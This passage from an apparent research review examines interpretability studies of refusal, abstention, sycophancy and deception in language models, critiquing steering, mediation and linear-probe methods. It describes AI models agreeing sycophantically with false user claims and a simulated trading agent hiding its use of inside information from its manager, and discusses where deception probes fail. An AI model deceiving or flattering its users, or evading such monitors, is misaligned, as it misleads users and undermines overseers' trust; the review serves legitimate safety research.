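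Interventions are better evidence about how the model produces a refusal. In Gemma, removing the detection component near the output left the model's next-word prediction essentially unchanged, and adding the difference in means moved behavior the wrong way. The measured directions therefore do not seem to carry the signal that directly produces a refusal. But removing the component this late would also have no effect if earlier layers had already used it to decide whether to refuse.

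Llama answered questions about real things and refused those about invented ones, so some route must exist. Galeone and colleagues accept this and suggest that the information may travel along a different detection direction or through several nonlinear steps. There are many candidate directions, since the two they found both separated the sets almost perfectly but had a cosine similarity of only 0.11.

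### Problems with no valid answer

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied problems that are impossible under formal rules, such as inverting a singular matrix or calling a text function on a number in Python. They paired these with similar answerable problems and tested 11 models on mathematics and code. They computed a recognition direction as the difference in means between the two sets, after removing the 100 axes along which answerable prompts vary most, since these mainly reflect topic and format. This direction separated impossible from answerable problems with an average AUC of 0.939 and a minimum of 0.841 across the 22 combinations of model and task. Models could still answer impossible problems as if they were valid, for example by giving 0 for the cotangent of −540°.

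Differences in length or difficulty could also explain the result. Du and Hu tested length on a separate set of school mathematics problems, matching the lengths so that length alone predicted no better than chance (AUC 0.500). Their method still scored 0.799. The recognition direction scored 0.61 at separating hard answerable problems from easy ones, compared with 0.96 at separating impossible problems from answerable ones. It may therefore track difficulty slightly, but not enough to explain the main result. The length control is less direct because it used different problems.

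With the 100 axes removed, the recognition direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction. In the full activations, the average was 0.240 and the highest value was 0.781, though Du and Hu attribute about four fifths of that overlap to topic and format. They conclude that the models recognize impossible problems but do not route this recognition into refusal.

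That conclusion depends on what the safety-refusal direction represents. It came from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, and Joad and colleagues found that this contrast has little in common with refusals of harmless requests. The low similarity may only reflect the fact that impossible problems are not harmful. Anticipating this objection, Du and Hu used only impossible problems and contrasted those where the model acknowledged the difficulty with those it answered anyway. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.40 with the recognition direction and 0.08 with the safety-refusal direction. Like one row of a crossed design, this comparison keeps the problems impossible while the response varies, but the model may also have registered the impossibility more weakly in the problems it answered.

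It is also unclear why recognizing an impossible problem should lead to refusal here. In eight combinations that Du and Hu checked, the models never explicitly refused any of the 50 impossible problems with a statement such as "I cannot answer". When the models detected the difficulty, they described it, for instance by calling a value undefined, which is a correct answer.

The recognition direction is nearly perpendicular to the safety-refusal direction, but steering along it changed a closely related behavior, whether models acknowledged the difficulty. Du and Hu tested four models on both subjects, adding the direction on answerable problems and subtracting it on impossible ones, which made 16 tests. In 10 of them, steering at the best strength changed the behavior at a rate at least 30 percentage points higher than steering along a random direction. In Mistral-7B, the advantage was between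 33 and 44 points in all four tests. In five of the other six tests, strong steering made at least 40 percent of the text degenerate.

### Control at natural strength

Because large steering vectors can exploit pathways that a model does not normally use, Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested only values that occur on real prompts. They paired questions about known and unknown entities, copied a feature's value from the unknown case into the known one, and measured how much of the natural difference in abstention appeared:

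installation = [Y(known, z from unknown) − Y(known, own z)] ÷ [Y(unknown, own z) − Y(known, own z)]

Y is the rate of abstaining (declining to answer), and z is the feature's value. Installation is the natural indirect effect divided by the total effect. Removal makes the opposite swap. A third test, rescue, disrupts an earlier part of the network, restores only the feature, and measures how much of the lost behavior returns.

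They applied these tests to a feature in Gemma 2-2B that Ferrando and colleagues (2025) had linked to unknown entities. Large steering vectors along the feature greatly increased abstention, but values in its natural range barely did, and installation reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference. An independently fitted refusal direction had effects at natural values, so the method can detect such effects.

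Difference-in-means directions between known and unknown entities gave mixed results. In Llama-3.1-8B, installation was strong but removal and rescue were weak. A second signal that could also trigger abstention would explain the weak removal but not the weak rescue, since restoring the direction should then have rescued the behavior. In Gemma, removal was stronger but installation and rescue were weak, which fits a signal that is necessary for abstention but not sufficient. The results depend on which representation researchers edit and which way they move it, so "the model knows that it does not know" is too simple a description of either model.

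Control was clearer in a newer model. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction at one layer. This raised refusals from 24 to 100 percent on well-known names and lowered them from 73 to 0 percent on unknown ones. Since the model refuses unknown names much more often without steering, the direction may also contain some of the refusal signal.

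Brzezinka's measurements without steering help separate familiarity from refusal. Among well-known athletes, the few the model refused to discuss mostly had lower familiarity readings (AUC 0.955). Among obscure and invented athletes, familiarity hardly predicted which questions the model would refuse (AUC about 0.6), but activations in late layers did predict this. Familiarity may therefore influence refusal while a later signal determines many individual cases.

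### Refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety

If ignorance and harm lead to refusal through a common signal, the directions for the two kinds of refusal should overlap. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* with 213 matched sets of four questions. Each set contains a question the model cannot answer, one it should not answer, and an acceptable version of each. They based the sets on an example about finding a phone number.

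| Reason for refusal | Refused version | Acceptable version |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named neighbor | The building's management office |

Son and colleagues used three chat models and three versions that they fine-tuned for both kinds of refusal. They kept a quadruple only if all six models refused and answered as intended. For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between refused and acceptable versions at the last token of the prompt. The highest cosine similarity between the two directions at any layer was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model.

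To measure what is shared, they split each direction into a part along the line halfway between the two and a part perpendicular to it. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39, out of a total length of 1. These figures follow directly from the cosine similarity c:

shared = √((1 + c)/2), specific = √((1 − c)/2)

The overlap is large, but 0.92 does not mean that the two directions share 92 percent of a mechanism, because even unrelated directions (c = 0) would have a "shared" part of 0.71.

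The overlap may also include more than refusal. In the phone number example, both refused versions name a person and both acceptable ones name an institution. Some topics, such as toxic chemicals, could make a question sound dangerous even when its target is invented. All the refused prompts belong to the group with a reason for refusal, so the comparison cannot separate the decision to refuse from a more general signal that something is wrong with the request.

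Probes transferred unevenly between the two kinds of refusal. A probe trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63 percent on safety refusals, where chance is 50 percent. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal. A simpler explanation is that the second probe learned to recognize invented names, which doesn't help it detect a request for a neighbor's number.

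They also found that the direction specific to knowledge refusals stood out mainly in the last layers, where it favored words about availability over words about law and privacy. They call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. This order is more plausible for the wording of a refusal than for its cause, since the model must detect a problem with a request before that problem can cause a refusal. The uneven transfer also appeared from early layers, so the model processes the two kinds of prompt differently well before the last layers.

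In the behavioral test, adding either direction generally increased refusals of both kinds of acceptable prompt. The effect was strongest in the fine-tuned Llama model, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. Joad and colleagues similarly found that directions from very different refusals steered models in much the same way. Son and colleagues then steered with only the part specific to each direction, using one matched pair of prompts. The knowledge part led to explanations about missing information, and the safety part led to explanations about safety. A single pair is not enough to establish this effect. They also did not remove the shared direction and count refusals, so they did not test how much ordinary refusals depend on it.

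### Confidence and abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report the most formal test of an upstream variable in this area in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave models four-choice factual questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions.

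GPT-4o's confidence in the first run predicted whether it would abstain in the second. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 percent. Because the first run offered no chance to abstain, the decision to abstain could not have affected the confidence measured there. The result is still correlational, so Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B.

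The steering vector came from 50 questions that the model answered correctly, 25 with a high margin and 25 with a low one. The margin was the probability of the best real answer minus the probability of abstaining. On 500 new questions, the model abstained 66.5 percent of the time under the strongest steering toward low confidence and 7.0 percent under the strongest steering toward high confidence. However, the vector could encode a preference for the fifth option, abstaining, instead of confidence, because the two groups also differed in the probability of abstaining, which averaged 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group.

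A mediation analysis was meant to separate these possibilities. The treatment was the signed strength of steering, and there were two parallel mediators:

M₁ = change in the highest probability of a real answer − change in the probability of abstaining

M₂ = predicted abstention rate with steering − predicted rate without it, at the same confidence

M₁ stands for a shift of confidence between the options, and M₂ for a change in the rule for when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues estimated M₂ from two fitted curves that relate abstention to the highest probability of a real answer. Their estimates are changes in the log-odds of abstaining per unit of steering strength.

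| Path | Estimate | Relative to total |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | −0.82 | 100% |
| Through confidence (M₁) | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through the rule (M₂) | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct | −0.32 | 39% |

Kumaran and colleagues say that the two mediators account for 93.3 percent of the effect, but the three paths add up to −1.09, or 133 percent of the total. They acknowledge this mismatch and attribute it to the logistic model, in which coefficients can grow when researchers add predictors. If the paths are instead expressed as shares of their sum, they come to about 50, 20 and 29 percent. The percentages therefore give at best a rough ranking of the paths.

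The causal reading assumes that nothing unmeasured confounds steering and abstention, and that steering changes confidence before confidence changes the choice. The first assumption is reasonable because the experimenters set the steering and compared each question with itself. But mediation also requires that nothing else affects both confidence and the choice, and controlling the steering does not guarantee this. When Kumaran and colleagues controlled for question difficulty, the confidence path still came to about 71 percent. That control addresses one possible confounder but does not establish the order of events.

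### Mediators computed from the output

The order is the more serious problem, because M₁ and the choice come from the same output probabilities. Gemma always picked the most probable of the five options, so it abstained exactly when the probability of abstaining exceeded that of every real answer. If B is a question's margin without steering, the margin with steering is B + M₁, and the model abstains when

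B + M₁ < 0

Without steering, the best real answer had an average probability of 0.37, and abstaining had 0.25. A question with those values has B = 0.12, and it flips to abstention exactly when M₁ falls below −0.12. This holds whatever steering changes inside the model. A vector that only promoted the label "5", without affecting how sure the model was of its answer, would also lower M₁, and the analysis would attribute the effect to confidence. M₂ isn't independent of the model's choices either, because the curves behind it were fitted to the choices it is supposed to explain.

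Another result in the paper supports this objection. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain below a stated level of confidence, its confidence in that same run correlated at −0.91 with abstention, and the stated level added little. They concluded that this confidence already reflected the decision whether to abstain, so they used the confidence measured in the first run instead. The same concern applies to the mediation analysis in Gemma, which used probabilities from runs that included the option to abstain.

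Abstention can depend on the prompt as well as on confidence. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took two-option questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models answered about 66 percent correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. This implies that they knew the answer to about a third of the questions, if they guessed on the rest. Kumaran and colleagues warned in their prompt that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had one. Steering could have changed how strongly Gemma responded to that warning.

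Output probabilities can serve as an outcome or as a measure of confidence taken from a separate run, but they cannot establish an internal pathway when they also determine the model's choice. A stronger test would build the confidence direction from runs without the option to abstain, and check that steering along it changes the model's confidence among the four real answers. Researchers could then add abstention as a fifth option and clamp the internal confidence signal while steering. If steering affects abstention through confidence, the abstention rate should stay near its usual level.

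Kumaran and colleagues applied linear probes to Gemma's activations just before it answered, in runs without an abstention option. The probes explained 58 percent of the variation in the model's output-based confidence and 39 percent of the variation in the confidence it stated when asked separately. Each measure helped predict abstention, which suggests that a single confidence direction would miss part of the cause.

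## Sycophancy: deference to the user or agreement in general

A sycophantic model tells users they are right when they are wrong. A direction that controls this behavior could encode deference, where the model changes its answer to suit the user, or agreement of any kind, including with users who are right. In the second case, steering against the direction would also make the model less willing to confirm true statements.

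Two studies seem to disagree about whether a sycophancy direction encodes deference to the user or agreement in general. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, changed sycophantic agreement while leaving agreement with true claims nearly untouched. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found that steering against sycophancy suppressed both kinds of agreement.

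### Agreement with true and false claims

Vennemeyer's group defined the behaviors by comparing the user's claim, the model's answer and the correct answer. For example, a user might state a belief about 18 − 12 and ask what the model thinks.

| | User claims 6 (true) | User claims 5 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the user's number | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model gives another number | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

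In this crossed design, Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. Otherwise, a model that answered 5 because it could not subtract would wrongly count as sycophantic. The right answer had to be about 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable answer and appear in at least 80 percent of 50 sampled replies. The researchers also varied praise separately by adding remarks such as "You are brilliant" to some replies.

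The directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise are each a difference in means between activations on examples that showed the behavior and activations on all the others, taken at the end of the model's reply. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 but only about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's cosine similarity with both stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models showed the same pattern.

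The separation of praise is the least surprising result, because the activations came from the end of replies that either contained flattering words or did not. Praise also depends on different circumstances. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) later compared the praise in a reply with what the user's contribution deserved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised too much in 41.9 percent of replies on moral reasoning but only 0.3 percent of those on chemistry questions.

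The fall in similarity from 0.99 to 0.07 does not require a separate variable for sycophancy. Suppose the activations at the end of a reply contain a vector A if the reply agrees with the user, and a vector T that combines two signals, one for a true claim and one for a true reply. If the four cells of the grid are equally common, the two directions are

sycophantic = ⅔(A − T), genuine = ⅔(A + T)

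and if A and T are at right angles, their cosine similarity is

(|A|² − |T|²) ÷ (|A|² + |T|²)

The similarity is 0.99 when T is 7 percent as long as A, and 0.07 when T is 93 percent as long. A single agreement signal would therefore produce the same change if a signal for truth joined it in the middle layers.

### Selective steering

Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction to one layer at a time and counted all three behaviors. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and the most affected other behavior by 1.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the changes were 7.1 and 0.6 points. Steering against the genuine-agreement direction in Qwen3-30B changed genuine agreement by 8.7 points and the other behaviors by at most 0.4 on average.

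They also removed the directions for the other two behaviors before steering, and steering still selectively changed the target behavior. They then projected each behavior's directions out of the activations and checked which behaviors they could still detect. In late layers, sycophantic agreement became undetectable only when they removed its own directions. In early layers, removing the directions for genuine agreement also made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, as expected if the two kinds of agreement begin as one signal.

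However, the steering results depend heavily on how often the unsteered model agreed. Because of the knowledge filter, it agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement only upward and genuine agreement only downward. A single direction for agreement in general would give the same results. Adding it would increase agreement with false claims but could barely raise agreement with true ones, which was already near its maximum. Subtracting it would reduce agreement with true claims but could barely lower agreement with false ones, which was already near zero.

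In a harder test, the measured shares could either rise or fall. The test used questions that invite common misconceptions, without a knowledge filter, and each user suggested an answer tentatively. The figures are shares of all replies by Qwen3-30B.

| Intervention | Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Subtract the sycophantic direction | 45.3% | 6.0% |
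| Add the sycophantic direction | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Subtract the genuine direction | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Add the genuine direction | 50.7% | 9.1% |

Each direction mainly affected its own behavior. This is better evidence of selectivity than the larger effects in the controlled experiment, although the changes were small despite a steering multiplier eight times as large. Genuine agreement was also rare before steering, which exaggerates the contrast in percentage points. Subtracting the sycophantic direction reduced agreement with false claims by 9 percent of its starting level and agreement with true claims by 3 percent.

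The researchers also tested conversations in which a user repeatedly presses a false assumption over several turns. Adding the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction. The two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more changes). These conversations contain only false assumptions, so they cannot show whether the steering left agreement with true ones unchanged.

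### Testing both sides of each topic

Buchan gave Llama-3-8B both sides of 25 topics, for example "Cats are better pets than dogs" in one conversation and the reverse in another. Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and say whether it agreed, and classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60 percent of the time. Seven topics qualified, most of them matters of taste such as tea versus coffee.

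Testing whether a model agrees with both a claim and its reverse distinguishes sycophancy from a stable opinion. The model agreed 90 percent of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16 percent of the time that movies are better than books. Together, these rates suggest a stable preference for books, though the first alone would look like sycophancy.

The steering direction was the mean activation before disagreeing replies minus the mean before agreeing ones, at layer 8 of 32 and the last token of the prompt. Adding it reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89 percent, from a starting rate of 93 percent. It also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 percent, from a starting rate of 96 percent. The 14 percent appears to exclude one factual topic, whether humans lived alongside dinosaurs, on which the unsteered model was uncertain.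 The drop was 20 percent over all six factual topics.

A direction that carried only deference should not have reduced agreement with true statements at all. But an equal push toward "no" would not obviously explain the large gap between 89 and 14 percent either. Buchan argues that the similar starting rates rule out an equal push. However, rates near 100 percent can correspond to large differences in how firmly a model agrees. A shift in log-odds that lowers agreement from 93 to 9 percent would lower it from 99.8 to only about 78 percent.

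Even so, an equal push fits the data poorly. The model initially accepted two of the five true statements, about vaccines and climate change, only 83 and 95 percent of the time. The same push would have lowered these rates to about 4 and 12 percent, and average agreement over all five statements to at most 63 percent. The observed average was about 82 percent. These estimates are rough, with only about 20 replies per statement, but they support Buchan's view that some agreement falls less under the push for a reason other than its starting rate.

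### How false claims alone can mislead

Suppose a direction only makes a model say "no" more often. If every claim in a test is false, every extra "no" is correct. Measured sycophancy falls and accuracy rises, so the direction appears to have removed deference.

A test that uses only false claims can also miss damage that steering does to factual judgments. The unsteered model in Buchan's experiment agreed with statements such as "The Earth is flat" less than 6 percent of the time. Steering could hardly lower that rate, so the damage was visible only when users said something true.

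In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 3 32B against sycophancy at a middle layer and tested it on eight true and eight false claims. All 16 replies contained the correct fact, both with and without steering. This is a weaker test of agreement than Buchan's, because a reply can begin by disagreeing with a true claim and still state the fact. With only 16 claims, the experiment could also easily miss a drop of 14 percent.

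### The effect of the casual prompt

Buchan repeated part of the experiment with two other prompts. The neutral prompt gave the model no role, and the expert prompt asked for an honest expert assessment. Buchan used the same steering vector at half strength.

| Prompt | Sycophantic topics, before → after steering | True statements, before → after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
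| Neutral | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
| Expert | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

The model's agreement with both sides therefore depended almost entirely on the casual prompt. That prompt may have made the model defer to the user, but it also contained an instruction to share its "genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis". A model playing a friend might agree that cats are better without giving up any view of its own. The neutral prompt changed the model's role, but it also dropped the words "I think", which had attributed the claim to the user.

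Steering reduced agreement with true statements more under the neutral prompt than in the casual setting, so Buchan suggests that the casual setting partly protected this agreement. The evidence is limited to three statements with ten replies each. The expert prompt also removed the casual setting, but agreement dropped by only 7 points under it.

### What the contrast and the layer explain

The choice of contrast explains much of the apparent disagreement. Buchan's agreeing group contained both sycophantic and factual agreement, so the subtraction was not set up to separate them. Vennemeyer and colleagues put the two kinds of agreement on opposite sides of each contrast.

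A toy model shows that both results could come from the same two variables. Let g be a push toward agreeing and t a push toward the correct answer. The score is g + t for repeating a true claim and g − t for repeating a false one.

| Direction added | Changes to g and t | Score for a false claim | Score for a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement against disagreement | g + 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sycophantic agreement against the rest | g + 1, t − 1 | +2 | 0 |
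| Genuine agreement against the rest | g + 1, t + 1 | 0 | +2 |

The first direction affects both kinds of agreement, as in Buchan's experiment, while the other two are selective. Yet the toy model has no variable for deference, so selective steering shows that an experimenter can control the two kinds separately, but not that the model has a separate mechanism for each.

Buchan's contrast also could not have isolated deference, because every prompt used to compute the direction had the same casual framing. Any pressure to please the user was present in both groups and largely canceled in the subtraction. The direction must reflect differences between prompts, probably between claims the model tends to accept and claims it tends to reject. It could not reflect differences between agreeing and disagreeing replies to the same prompt, because those came from random sampling after the point where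 Buchan read the activations.

The choice of layer explains less, because Buchan found that steering at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B also reduced agreement with true statements. Layer 16 is halfway through the network, and by that relative depth the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had separated in Qwen3-30B. They were still nearly the same at the relative depth of layer 8, so a direction from that layer might be expected to affect both kinds of agreement.

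Buchan also reports that the model represents the two kinds of agreement in distinct subspaces, even at layer 8. The ten main directions of variation in each group had an overlap of 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 when Buchan split the same activations at random. The steering direction lay about equally within both subspaces (31 and 33 percent). This could be another case of information that researchers can read but not control. However, one group covered topics such as tea and cats and the other covered topics such as vaccines and evolution, whereas each random half contained both. The low overlap may therefore reflect subject matter rather than kinds of agreement, which would also make it consistent with the cosine of 0.99 in Qwen's early layers.

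The two studies also defined sycophantic agreement differently. In one it meant repeating a known falsehood, and in the other it mostly meant endorsing both sides of a matter of taste. Agreement about taste may be easier to disrupt because the model has no stored fact to support its answer. The researchers also used different models and read the activations at different points. A direction taken from the end of a reply can reflect that the model has just written something false, but at the end of the prompt the model has not yet replied. Buchan tried to repeat the experiment on Mistral-7B, but steering lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96 to 85 percent, too small a drop to test whether the effect was selective.

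### When deference means disagreeing

In both studies, deferring to the user meant agreeing with the user's claim. Some questions separate deference from agreement. If a user says they reject a statement and then asks whether the model agrees with it, the deferential answer is "Disagree".

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophancy develops during training. They computed a direction from 450 questions with two lettered options by contrasting the letter that matched the user's view with the other letter. Strong positive steering along this direction made models favor "Agree" even when the user's view called for "Disagree".

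The effect was clearest in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its average probability of choosing the sycophantic option fell from 0.83 to 0.65 when the researchers added the direction, and to 0.57 when they subtracted it. Most of the questions listed "Agree" as option A, and adding the direction raised the log-odds of A over B by 3.5. When they swapped the order of the options, adding the direction lowered those log-odds by 1.4. If the preferences for the word "Agree" and the letter A are additive, about 2.5 of the 3.5 came from the word and 1.1 from the letter.

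Steering only the tokens of the model's own turn removed the push toward "Agree" and left a very small effect of the expected sign. In free-form replies, adding the direction more than doubled SmolLM3's sycophancy score, from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, while random directions raised it to 27.0 on average. But each of the 20 prompts ended by asking for agreement ("right?"), so this test could not distinguish deference from agreement in general. Yang and colleagues had built the direction specifically from sycophantic answers, so other sycophancy vectors may also push models toward "Agree".

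### Signals in individual attention heads

Buchan suggests that a few attention heads could carry a signal specific to sycophancy that is diluted when their outputs enter the residual stream. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked two small models factual questions, challenged every answer ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"), and counted how often the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. Probes on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B detected this change with up to 99.6 percent accuracy.

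In Gemma, steering the residual stream slightly raised the share of correct answers that became incorrect, from 40.7 to 41.2 percent, while steering selected attention heads lowered it to 34.4 percent. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering attention heads lowered the share from 51.7 to 25.0 percent, while using random directions in the heads lowered it only to 42.7 percent.

Head steering reduced harmful changes much more than helpful ones, so it probably did not simply make the models refuse to change their answers, which would also have improved this measure. The accuracy figures that Genadi and colleagues report imply that steering raised the share of initially wrong answers corrected after the challenge from about 24 to 39 percent in Gemma and lowered it only from about 25 to 22 percent in Llama. Head steering may have worked partly by making the models more accurate, although steering along a separate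 truthfulness direction improved Gemma's accuracy without reducing its harmful changes.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also points to the heads. It reports that ablating certain heads substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the ablated model still agrees readily with users who are right.

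### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out why the two studies disagree, researchers would have to compute both contrasts in the same models, from the same claims, at every layer, before and after the reply. They would then add and subtract each direction and record the log-odds of agreement with true and false claims, because log-odds, unlike percentages, are not limited to a range of 0 to 100. If the choice of contrast explains the disagreement, the agree-versus-disagree direction should affect both kinds of agreement in every model, and the sycophantic direction should be selective in every model from the middle layers on. If the results change with the model or the reading position, the contrast is not the main cause.

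Identifying deference also requires a contrast that changes the user's stated belief while keeping the question fixed. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) does this, defining sycophancy as a change in the answer caused by the user's belief. It compares four versions of each question, with the belief stated or omitted and with an answer that matches or opposes it, so that agreement that would have occurred without the stated belief cancels out.

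Even this contrast could measure something broader than deference to the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models give too much weight to claims in their context, whether or not the user holds them. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, models more often agreed with the source. Three kinds of prompt would separate deference from this broader tendency.

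| Prompt | If the direction carries general agreement | If it carries deference | If it carries reliance on any stated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asserts a false claim and asks whether the model agrees with it | More "yes" | More "yes" | More "yes" |
| The user denies a true claim and asks whether the model agrees with it | More "yes" | More "no" | More "no" |
| The user reports a stranger's false claim without taking a side, and asks whether the model agrees with it | More "yes" | No change | More "yes" |

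The entries show the expected effect of adding the direction. Most sycophancy tests use only the first kind of prompt, where all three explanations predict the same answer.

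## Deception: intent, falsehood or role-play

A model that agrees with a user's false claim may represent that claim as false, but that alone does not make it deceptive. A typical deception has three parts: a belief, a statement that contradicts it, and an aim to make someone accept the statement. Some replies have the contradicting statement or the aim, but not both. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome.

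| Reply | Contradicts what the speaker believes | Aims to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake | No | No |
| Sarcasm, or a game of giving only wrong answers | Yes | No |
| An actor reciting a character's lie | Yes, if a recited line counts as a statement | No |
| A lie | Yes | Yes |
| A true answer that leaves out the important part | No | Yes |

Most datasets contrast lies with plain honest answers and leave out the other rows. Their deceptive examples also tend to share an instruction to lie, a villain role, false content, or high stakes such as a crime to cover up. A direction or probe computed from such data can track any of these instead of deception.

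### Probes trained on contrasting instructions

Much recent work starts from the probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplied a factual statement as its reply. They trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the training data included "The blue whale is the" but not the word that made the statement true or false. They trained another probe on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

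The probes transferred to quite different situations, such as a simulated trading agent that hid its use of inside information from its manager. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the alarm threshold. Correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2 percent.

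### False alarms on sarcasm and recital

Gupta and colleagues tested both probes on tasks where the model produces false or deceptive-sounding text without trying to fool anyone, so any output the probes flag as deceptive is a false positive.

| Honest task | What the model writes | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | The opposite of the truth, marked as irony | 87–100% |
| "Wrong answers only" | An absurd answer, as the game requires | 87–100% |
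| Recital | A character's lie, as a line in a rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Translation or paraphrase | Someone else's lie, in Spanish or in other words | Below 36% |
| Visiting alien | A newcomer's description of Earth | Below 36% |
| Medieval peasant | Beliefs of the period, such as that eyes can see evil spirits | 96% (role-play probe), 4% (instruction probe) |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes do not detect an intent to deceive. They suggest that the probes respond to role-play, to false information, or to deception as a topic. For the instruction probe, none of these explanations fits all the results. The peasant's replies are false and in character but rarely trigger the probe, which counts against the first two. The translation prompts describe a deception in detail, which counts against the third.

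The instruction probe's results fit better if the probe responds when the model knowingly says something untrue. The sarcastic speaker, the player and the actor all know that their words are false, while the peasant believes his. But the first three tasks also instruct the model to say something false, whereas the peasant task instructs it to say what the peasant believes. The results therefore cannot show whether the probe responds to knowingly saying something false or to following an instruction to do so.

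Some of the low rates may have simpler causes. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there was nothing false to detect. The example translation and paraphrase end with honest remarks about the task. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's score over the whole reply, so these remarks would dilute a signal from the false part.

The same paper distinguishes three levels of evidence. Behavioral evidence shows what a model does in a given setting, such as how often it contradicts a fact it was told. Functional evidence shows that the behavior has a consistent effect, such as misleading real users. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behavior happens, and requires interventions and tests of alternative explanations. A study can establish a narrow mechanism without first showing an effect on users. A claim that a probe detects intent needs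 causal-mechanistic evidence.

### Whether contrasting instructions capture intent

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that probes of this kind do capture intent. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance (71.0 percent on Llama-3.3-70B), while the layer explained 2.7 percent and the facts 2.5 percent. They reason that new facts change only the content of a statement, while new instructions change the kind of deception the model intends.

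These figures show that the instructions matter, but not that intent is the reason. The share also depends on how much the instructions differed from one another, and would have been smaller if they had been near-synonyms.

A more basic problem is that each pair of instructions changes several things at once. One pair tells the model either to "State the ground truth exactly as given" or to "State the opposite or clearly contradictory fact." A chat model usually tells the truth anyway, so only the dishonest instruction asks it to depart from its normal behavior. The contrast is then roughly

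r = o + p + i

where o stands for obeying an order to say something false, p for playing a dishonest character, and i for aiming to mislead. All three change together in every pair, so no choice of facts can separate them. "Wrong answers only" includes o without i, and the instruction probe fired on it in at least 87 percent of cases.

One result does support Natarajan and colleagues. They also trained probes on seven control pairs about behaviors such as joking, role-play and protecting privacy. The scores of these probes formed a separate cluster, so the deception probes do not respond to just any change of instruction. They may still be detecting obedience to an order to mislead, since all the deception pairs involve such an order.

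The probe trained with the standard instruction pair did badly on a set of questions about known facts in which a role puts the model under pressure to lie. Its AUC was 0.374, so it tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe that detected the intent to mislead should have scored the lies higher. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about known software problems, and the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

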